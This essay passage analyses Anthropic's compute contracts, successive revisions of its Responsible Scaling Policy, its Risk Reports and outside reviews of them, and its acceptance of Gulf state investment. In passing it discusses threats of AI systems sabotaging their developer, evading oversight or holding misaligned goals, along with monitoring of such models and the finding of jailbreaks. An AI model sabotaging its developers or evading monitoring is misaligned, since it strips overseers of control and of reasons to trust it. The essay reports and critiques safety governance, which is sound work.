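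"Everything else" includes training runs and experiments, some of which may be safety research, and probably Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff. It may also include some use by free users, depending on Anthropic's accounting. Even so, the split is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic buys compute mainly to keep up with orders.

Past spending does not show how Anthropic will use the capacity it has yet to receive. According to EconoTimes, the company says the investment is for research, model development, customer demand and its own use of Claude, but the reported figures do not divide the $895.4 billion among these purposes. Anthropic may not be able to divide it in advance, because the same chips can often both train models and serve customers. Forlini described software that Anthropic built to move work between different suppliers' chips, so it could later train a model on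 capacity it contracted for to meet customer demand. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish how many chip-hours it uses each year for training, for customers and for its own use of Claude.

### AI that builds AI

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. In his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

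Anthropic treats AI-driven research as necessary for beating its competitors, which largely supports the Center for AI Safety's complaint that the company warns of recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors. This is also better evidence of racing than the size of Anthropic's compute bill, which could grow simply because more people use its products.

In the November 2 amendment, Rijo reported, Anthropic added a warning that it might "imminently" meet its scaling policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would bring additional safety requirements. Companies tend to list every serious risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording may make this sound nearer than Anthropic's researchers believe it is. But the company said it had based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

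Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down how much it would be willing to give up for safety. This matters for the safety brand because investors were valuing a company whose leaders had said publicly that its technology could be catastrophic. Investors could be told that Anthropic's models carry risks without being told that it might one day give up a large share of its revenue to avoid a disaster.

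### Anthropic's case for the spending

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, accepts that Amodei's fears are real. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that they take "a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock listing.

Anthropic argues that a company can't work at the frontier without spending on this scale. Its prospectus said that developing and deploying frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", for which it competes with some of the world's richest companies. Anthropic also anticipated criticism of the spending, warning of investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (quoted in Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*). When it raised money in May, its announcement, also published by the investor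 GIC, listed safety and interpretability research first among the uses, ahead of more compute, but did not say how much would go to each.

The argument from competition is good but limited. Anthropic has had to pay heavily for compute it did not reserve in time, and long contracts are cheaper. It has also kept some freedom to adjust, because for its new dedicated data centers it secures the buildings and power early but orders chips only when it knows more about what it needs.

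Anthropic's need for compute does not explain why it agreed to pay Google and Amazon whether or not it used their machines, given that it might have to stop for safety reasons. It could have asked for the right to suspend payments during a safety pause, even at a higher price. The reported terms of its largest contracts include no such right, and whether Anthropic asked for one is not publicly known.

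## Revisions of the Responsible Scaling Policy

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic promised in the RSP to stop training or deploying more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. No law or contract enforced the promise, but it was the most definite commitment the company had made to put safety before sales. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times and dropped the promise in version 3.0.

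### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic issued version 1.0 of the policy two months after releasing Claude 2. It was built from if-then commitments. If a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0 that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because those levels were for models several generations away.

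Anthropic had to test its models about every three months and leave a buffer, so that a model would not pass a threshold unnoticed between tests. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, the company had to pause. According to GovAI, an AI governance research group, the original policy had one narrow exception, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it.

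Anthropic called this a forcing function. A team that wanted to launch a new model would have to finish the safeguards first, so commercial pressure would speed up safety work instead of crowding it out. The company also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. Both ideas depended on people believing that Anthropic would hold a model back.

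### Versions 2.0 and 2.1

Version 2.0 took effect on October 15, 2024, a week before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic admitted to four lapses under the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late and changed some tests for autonomous behavior without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic prompting techniques, which can make a model look less capable than it is. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the buffer the policy required.

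These were broken promises, though small ones, and Anthropic judged that they had posed minimal risk. It responded partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the three-month interval to six months and replaced the numerical buffer with a general requirement to estimate how much further progress might improve a model.

Anthropic kept the pause commitment but made the process for deciding when to pause more flexible. Anthropic would make a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds, instead of running tests fixed in advance. It also added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. If a model could survive and copy itself without human help, this would now trigger further testing and faster preparation, but not automatically stronger safeguards.

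The exception for emergencies also grew. GovAI found that version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate the danger. On paper, the promise to pause was thus conditional on rivals' behavior 16 months before Anthropic removed it.

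Version 2.1 followed on March 31, 2025, five weeks after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 when it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and AI R&D-5 when it could dramatically speed up progress. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define its tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, saying that dangerous capabilities do not group neatly into levels. That reason is plausible, but without the commitment, Anthropic could reach ASL-3 before it had said how it would recognize a model that needed ASL-4.

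### The May 2025 security change

Anthropic issued version 2.2 of the policy on May 14, 2025. This version changed one footnote, which listed the attackers that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it turned on ASL-3 safeguards.

Until then, the only insiders on that list had been "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning very capable employees under a government's control. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, so it no longer had to show that its security would stop a skilled employee who tried to steal the weights without any government's help.

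Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argued that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, than through theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. It also argued that the risk from automated research came mainly from an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

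The point about automated research is sound. The argument about weapons is less convincing, because a thief who published the weights would also give many people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not take it back. Having few capable insiders makes theft less likely but does not limit the damage.

The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic had already reconsidered which attackers ASL-3 should cover in October 2024, when it also published plans for a program against insider threats and for requiring several people to approve access to the weights. In May it kept those plans but removed the requirement that the measures work against a skilled insider, just before that requirement would have applied to a product. Engineers preparing for the launch may have found that the old wording covered attackers whom nobody had meant to include. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could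 have met the old standard. If it could not, the old policy would have required it to delay Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic published the change and described it as a minor revision. The change was short, but a safety standard written in advance is useful mainly because the company can't adjust it to fit what it has managed to build.

### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language from version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, the same month it released Claude Opus 4.6. GovAI reported that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause.

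Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

| Dangerous capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
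| Helping expert teams make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and share the most worrying threats with policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can resist a state |
| Sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily | Describe the system's abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in public | Make a strong argument that the system won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
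| Automating or greatly speeding up research | Work on stronger security, keep and analyze records of critical AI development, test alignment, and get outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, malicious insiders and dangerous goals in the AI itself |

The last row of the table covers the insiders whom Anthropic excluded in May 2025. It recommends that companies with AI this advanced protect it even from employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation if other companies don't.

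To replace the forcing function, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The company calls the goals ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met the goal of launching "moonshot" security projects, or long-shot research into much stronger protection. Meeting that goal shows only that the projects had started. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports a more substantial success in October 2026, when the company finished, almost three months early, an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The goal was for the system to match or beat all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such flaws, and Anthropic assessed the result itself.

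The company also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. In them it must assess the overall risk from its models, say whether the benefits justify that risk, and explain its decisions to go ahead. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board.

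Anthropic must obtain an external review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and its public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete version of the report and can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

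The remaining duty to delay is in an appendix. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their level of safety, delaying if necessary. It must also make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar, but it need not delay to do so.

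These conditions will rarely hold when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it worries about. In that case, Anthropic may pause but is not required to.

### Anthropic's reasons and the people who felt misled

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

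The company also said that governments had moved slowly and that the US government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. It said some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, citing the research organization RAND, which had found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it said that would have undermined the policy's intent.

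Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise to avoid a harm it expected rather than one that had already occurred.

GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first reacted badly to the rewrite but came to view it more favorably. They thought the problem of acting alone was real, and that admitting it was better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They pointed out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They valued the Risk Reports, especially for covering models the public can't use, and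 noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

But Williams and Freund listed many ways in which the policy had become weaker. Anthropic no longer promised security against state-level thieves. It replaced strong default safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless, with weaker ones that it would raise if rivals were careful or if it had a clear lead. The new transparency measures relied largely on self-reporting. Williams and Freund also argued that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, while a report saying that risk is unacceptable but deployment will continue would not have the same effect. They added that if only regulation could solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it.

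GovAI reported that people who had trusted the promise complained that Anthropic had let them believe the pause was binding and had not corrected them. The policy stated the commitment in its opening lines but put the exception for rivals in a footnote. Some supporters had accepted Evan Hubinger's answer in 2024 that the RSP was the real promise, and its central commitment had now been removed.

The collective-action argument may justify changing the policy, but it does not answer that complaint, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and could have made the condition as prominent as the promise. In February, Anthropic openly rewrote the promise before it came due. This did not break the promise, since nobody has shown that Anthropic was obliged to pause at the time. The change also had commercial value, because when Anthropic filed to sell shares eight months later, it no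 longer had a public commitment that might force it to stop developing its main product. There is no evidence that the listing was the motive.

On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own. Version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a threshold close to the higher one, which makes the timing of the rewrite look worse. However, Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which partly served the same purpose, before it was required to.

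### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic made four more revisions in the next five months:

- **Version 3.1**, on April 2, came out in the same month as Claude Mythos Preview. It clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it.
- **Version 3.2**, on April 29, let the LTBT request an external review and gave it the power to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also had to brief the trustees regularly.
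- **Version 3.3**, on May 26, preceded Claude Opus 4.8 by two days. Anthropic raised the level of skill that would count as a danger for new kinds of weapons, so that a model would have to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists. But it lowered the scale of harm it had in mind, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse.
- **Version 3.4**, on July 8, came a month after Claude Mythos 5 and appears to be the latest. Anthropic had to disclose when it cut material from a public Risk Report. It no longer had to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees.

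The changes to the research threshold matter most. In version 3.0, Anthropic set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, the company explained that it meant doubling the rate of AI progress. That is harder, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips or experiments.

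By version 3.4, the definition had become quite exact. If developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, a gain of about 81 times. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress that fast and AI's own work plausibly accounts for much of the increase. A model can also cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

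The July version also excluded cases where progress from other sources slowed and AI's contribution only made up the difference. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed in such cases, however much of the research AI was doing. The company wanted to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and here the pace might stay steady. That aim is reasonable, but a company could come to depend almost entirely on AI researchers without crossing the threshold.

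### California's SB 53 and internal use

Anthropic can change the RSP whenever its board approves, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers, and send the state regular summaries of how they assess the risks from using their own models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

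Anthropic meets these duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the RSP, so breaking a promise in the RSP does not automatically break the law. However, SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a dishonest Risk Report could fall under that rule.

Critics say Anthropic's compliance framework makes no binding commitments about internal use. This would be a serious weakness, because an AI system could speed up research or sabotage its developer before it is released to the public. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address risks from internal use, including a model evading oversight, but lets the developer choose the measures. A developer could therefore satisfy the law with a general description, leaving the attorney general little to enforce.

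The RSP requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analyzed publicly. This is the company's clearest commitment on internal models, but the state can't directly enforce the RSP.

### What reviewers made of the Risk Reports

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined that argument with access to some private material. METR's (2026) *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. When METR published the review in May, it said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

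The next report, in August, was 186 pages long. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic now rated the risk from misaligned AI as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic was also less confident about automated research, because its models had outgrown its best tests. And it disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

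Anthropic had specifically promised under version 3.0 to maintain those filters regardless of what rivals did. The gap was apparently accidental, and the public knows about it because Anthropic reported it. Depending on how much it let through, it may be the closest Anthropic has recently come to breaking a promise in the policy.

The reports do contain material that a company concerned only with its image would leave out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admitted he had been wrong to doubt their value. The episodes he highlighted include AI agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions and with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior.

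Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

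This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because a safety case that rests on models' limited ability stops holding as they improve, and Anthropic is working hard to improve them. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, before METR's staff became embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

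METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders cannot separate the two.

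Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before it told investors this, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible, but they leave unclear whether Anthropic yet has a "highly capable" model, the condition for mandatory external review and for the duties to delay.

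The announcement counts against the suspicion that Anthropic had redefined the threshold to avoid ever having to cross it. It also shows how much the February rewrite mattered. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold like this would have required stronger safeguards or a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must carry out its own safety plans and may have to submit to outside review, but it must delay only in the circumstances the appendix sets out.

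Anthropic can still choose to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models in November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The 2023 policy was meant to let outsiders know in advance when Anthropic would have to make such a decision, but now they mostly have to rely on its judgment.

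## Gulf state money and the case against authoritarian AI

Anthropic has needed very large investors to pay for compute, and since 2025 it has taken money from state funds in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), both authoritarian monarchies. Over the same period, it has argued that the United States must keep authoritarian governments from leading in AI. Amodei expected people to call this hypocrisy, and in a leaked July 2025 message to staff he explained why he thought they would be wrong.

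### Why Anthropic wants democracies to lead

In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that democracies need to be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, or authoritarian states might overpower them or use AI to abuse their own people. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* later set that passage beside his message to staff. Amodei also expects AI to make repression worse because autocrats now depend on people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to their cruelty. In a passage that Platformer quotes, he wrote that AI-enabled autocracies "would not have such limits".

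Anthropic made its fullest case against authoritarian AI in *2028*, a policy paper published on May 14, 2026. The paper argued that access to advanced chips largely decides who can build the best models, and that China can't make enough of these chips. It cited an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thought American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028 if the United States tightened its export controls.

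Anthropic also wanted to close a loophole in US law, which restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. A Chinese company can therefore train models on American chips in another country's data center. Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were doing this in Southeast Asia.

Anthropic argued partly on safety grounds, saying that if Chinese and American companies were neck and neck, they would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. But chip controls also hold back Anthropic's competitors and cost it little, so its support for them is weak evidence of its sincerity. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* goes further and compares the company's confidence in its views on China to religious dogma.

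Anthropic gave two reasons for focusing on China. It considers the Chinese Communist Party the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench its rule, and it sees China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories trying to build frontier AI. But it also wrote that it was concerned about "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems". Whether that includes the Gulf monarchies depends on how powerful a state must be to count.

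### The ban on Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic has turned away business over these views. Its terms already barred customers in China and some other places, but companies based there had been getting access through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 4, 2025) closed that route. Anthropic now refuses any organization that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those places, wherever it operates.

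The company reasoned that an authoritarian government can compel a business to share data or help its intelligence services, even if the people running the business object. It also worried about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's answers.

According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), Anthropic was the first major American AI company to publicly exclude customers because of who owned them, and the ban could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive had discussed the cost with the Financial Times. The company's annualized revenue had just passed $5 billion, so even a $200 million loss would have been about 4%.

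That cost makes the ban fairly good evidence that Anthropic sincerely opposes authoritarian AI, and the company acted without waiting for its rivals. But keeping Chinese laboratories from copying Claude also protects Anthropic's business.

### Which Gulf funds invested

Anthropic at first turned away some Gulf money, declining investment from Saudi Arabia in 2024, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reports that Amodei gave national security as the reason.

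The same year, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its large stake in Anthropic. The buyers included an Emirati state firm and Hussain Sajwani, a private investor who chairs the Dubai property developer DAMAC. Sajwani paid $50 million for shares that he valued at about $3 billion in November 2026, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. FTX's estate received the proceeds, so the sales did not fund Anthropic, but they gave a Gulf government a stake in the company before Anthropic sought Gulf capital.

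Anthropic began raising money from Gulf states directly in 2025:

| Date | Transaction | Gulf state investor | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion round, valuing Anthropic at $183 billion | Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | "Significant" investor |
| February 2026 | $30 billion round, at $380 billion | MGX, an Abu Dhabi state technology investor | Co-leader |
| February 2026 | The same $30 billion round | QIA | "Significant" investor |
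| May 2026 | $65 billion round, at $965 billion | MGX | "Significant" investor |
| November 2026 | Stock listing, at $83 a share | MGX | Buyer of more shares |

The roles in the three private rounds come from Anthropic's announcements. Anthropic named QIA in the first, and bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) noted that the size of the fund's investment remained undisclosed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) said Anthropic had "previously ignored" Middle Eastern state wealth, though it had refused Saudi money.

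Anthropic (2026) listed MGX as one of five co-leaders of the February round, behind two leaders. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA took part in the May round, but the list of significant investors in the announcement, which GIC (2026) also published, includes MGX and not QIA. The Qatari fund may have invested too little to be listed.

Anthropic didn't announce how much each fund paid or what rights came with the shares. This is common in private fundraising, but it means outsiders can't check how far the investments stayed within the limits Amodei had told his staff to expect.

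Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that MGX owned shares before the February round and bought more in the listing. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the end of the first day of trading, when a share cost $97.17. MGX must therefore own more than 200 million shares. The gain equals about 2% of investors' valuation of Anthropic in May.

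### What Amodei told his staff

WIRED's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All* quotes the message at length. Amodei began with the company's need for capital. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without access to it.

He did not say it would be impossible, and later events suggest it would not have been. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic still had nearly all the money it had raised. Nobody could have counted on that in July 2025, and a large reserve probably helped persuade suppliers to sign long contracts. But by the stock listing, the argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money had become weak. Bloomberg reported that investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, so Anthropic could presumably have sold MGX's allotment to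 other investors.

Amodei acknowledged that taking the money would probably enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", but he thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success. This argument is reasonable for customers and shareholders in general, since nobody can screen all of them, but it is less persuasive for a state fund that Anthropic chose to approach. Abu Dhabi's benefit was also large, at $20 billion.

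An Anthropic spokesperson told WIRED that the supply chain for frontier models should be on American soil, and that the company served the Middle East commercially in line with its usage policy. Neither statement addressed the downside Amodei had described to employees, and the public learned of his reasoning only because of the leak.

### Whether money without votes brings influence

Amodei's main safeguard was to accept only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", so that the Gulf states would gain no leverage over the company. This should work as far as formal control goes. The prospectus describes non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. It also gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so MGX could not outvote them whichever kind of share it owned.

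But an investor can have influence without votes if the company hopes for more of its money. Amodei himself wrote that the prospect of investment in future rounds could give the Gulf states "some soft power" and make later requests harder to resist. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to other things, which in context seems to mean hosting data centers in the region. He proposed raising as much as possible without such concessions and then to "hold firm if they ask".

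That statement of resolve does not remove the pressure, which is stronger when an investor is harder to replace. In July 2025 the Gulf funds could offer many times Anthropic's annual revenue, and few others could match them. In late 2026 Anthropic has well over $200 billion in cash and investments, and it can sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has contracted for, so it may have to raise money again, but it no longer needs any particular fund. The danger was greatest in the year after Amodei wrote the message, and it would return if Anthropic's growth stalled and other investors lost interest.

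Influence of this kind is hard to detect because it may consist of a company keeping quiet. One possible sign is Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, which urged the US government to promote American AI hardware around the world but never mentioned the Gulf. Ten months earlier, Amodei had called large training clusters there a danger. The paper may have left out the Gulf because it is about China, and no public evidence connects the omission to the investors. But the paper leaves unclear whether Anthropic still opposes large data centers in the Gulf.

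### Why data centers are a different risk

In his message, Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it AI hardware. He said it was dangerous to hand the AI supply chain to authoritarian governments because they could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. For the same reason, he objected to selling chips to China and to building large training clusters in the Middle East.

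The distinction between hosting data centers and selling shares is sound. A government with a huge data center on its territory can threaten to cut off the power, demand some of the capacity or seize the chips. A shareholder has none of these powers and gets only a share of the profits and perhaps some information about the company.

US permission is the main limit on Abu Dhabi's access to the best chips, and a gain on Anthropic's shares does not change that. MGX could spend such a gain on chips, since it invests in computing as well as in AI companies. Varghese reports that it and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, and that it is planning a campus in France with up to 3 gigawatts of capacity. But Abu Dhabi was already very rich. The profits would matter more if the investor were a poor state that could not otherwise afford an AI program.

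### What Anthropic could achieve by acting alone

Amodei next argued that Anthropic faced a collective action problem. It had pushed hard for a rule against big data centers in the Middle East because, without one, companies would gain an advantage by getting ever closer to Gulf governments. The effort failed. By his account, the typical rival was now content to move its largest training runs to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, which put Anthropic at a disadvantage. He wanted to reduce that disadvantage in a "less objectionable" way. He saw nothing inconsistent in wanting to ban something and then reluctantly doing it after the ban had failed and everyone else had gone ahead.

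This is right as a general principle, but it doesn't fit the case well, because Anthropic had wanted a rule about data centers and Amodei was defending investment. If investment is as harmless as his previous argument implies, he didn't need this one. If it is a milder form of the entanglement that data centers create, Anthropic was joining the race to the bottom it had warned about, though more slowly than its rivals.

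Refusing Gulf money would have had little direct effect, because Abu Dhabi's MGX also holds stakes in xAI and in OpenAI, where it co-led a $122 billion round. The indirect effect is harder to judge. Amodei's reasoning was the opposite of the "race to the top", because he assumed that other companies would set the standard and Anthropic would have to adjust.

About seven weeks after the message, Anthropic unilaterally cut off Chinese-controlled customers in the same week that it announced Qatar's investment. The two decisions can be reconciled, because cutting off a customer stops it from openly buying Claude even if no other company does the same, while refusing an investor mostly sends the money elsewhere. Cutting off the customers also meant giving up revenue in the hundreds of millions, whereas Amodei thought the Gulf could supply "many billions" even without concessions. The record fits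 a company that will give up money for its principles up to a limit, which the Gulf money apparently exceeded.

### Chips for China and capital from the Gulf

Anthropic can therefore consistently oppose chip sales to China while taking Gulf capital. Export controls are meant to deny computing power to a rival state that has talented laboratories and a powerful army but lacks chips. Selling a minority stake to Qatar or the UAE would bring Anthropic money from a smaller state that is friendly to the United States. Amodei has described the aim as defeating "our autocratic adversaries", which would exclude autocratic partners.

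Anthropic also did not break any known promise. The 2024 refusal concerned Saudi Arabia, and none of the company's announcements names a Saudi state fund. WIRED noted that Anthropic had not said whether its position on Saudi Arabia had changed.

The gap is between Anthropic's conduct and its broader moral language. Anthropic usually argues that democracies should lead in AI because authoritarian governments use it to watch and silence their own people, not because China is strong and hostile. That reason applies to Gulf monarchies as well as to China. A narrower argument about military power and chips would have been easier to reconcile with Anthropic's list of investors.

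### MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon and G42

The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) made this criticism in June, nine days after Anthropic announced its second round with MGX. The article notes that the UAE bans political parties and punishes dissent severely, and that Freedom House scores the country 18 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties.

Much of the article is about MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the UAE's national security and intelligence chief. He chairs the AI company G42 as well, one of MGX's founding partners. The evidence linking him to surveillance is older than the investment:

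- In 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was spying on people through a messaging app called ToTok.
- In 2020 Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, traced ToTok to Tahnoon through G42 and placed him at the center of many hacking operations.
- In 2025 an engineer who had worked at G42 told WIRED that AI had analyzed all of ToTok's voice, video and text chats for anything the government thought suspicious.

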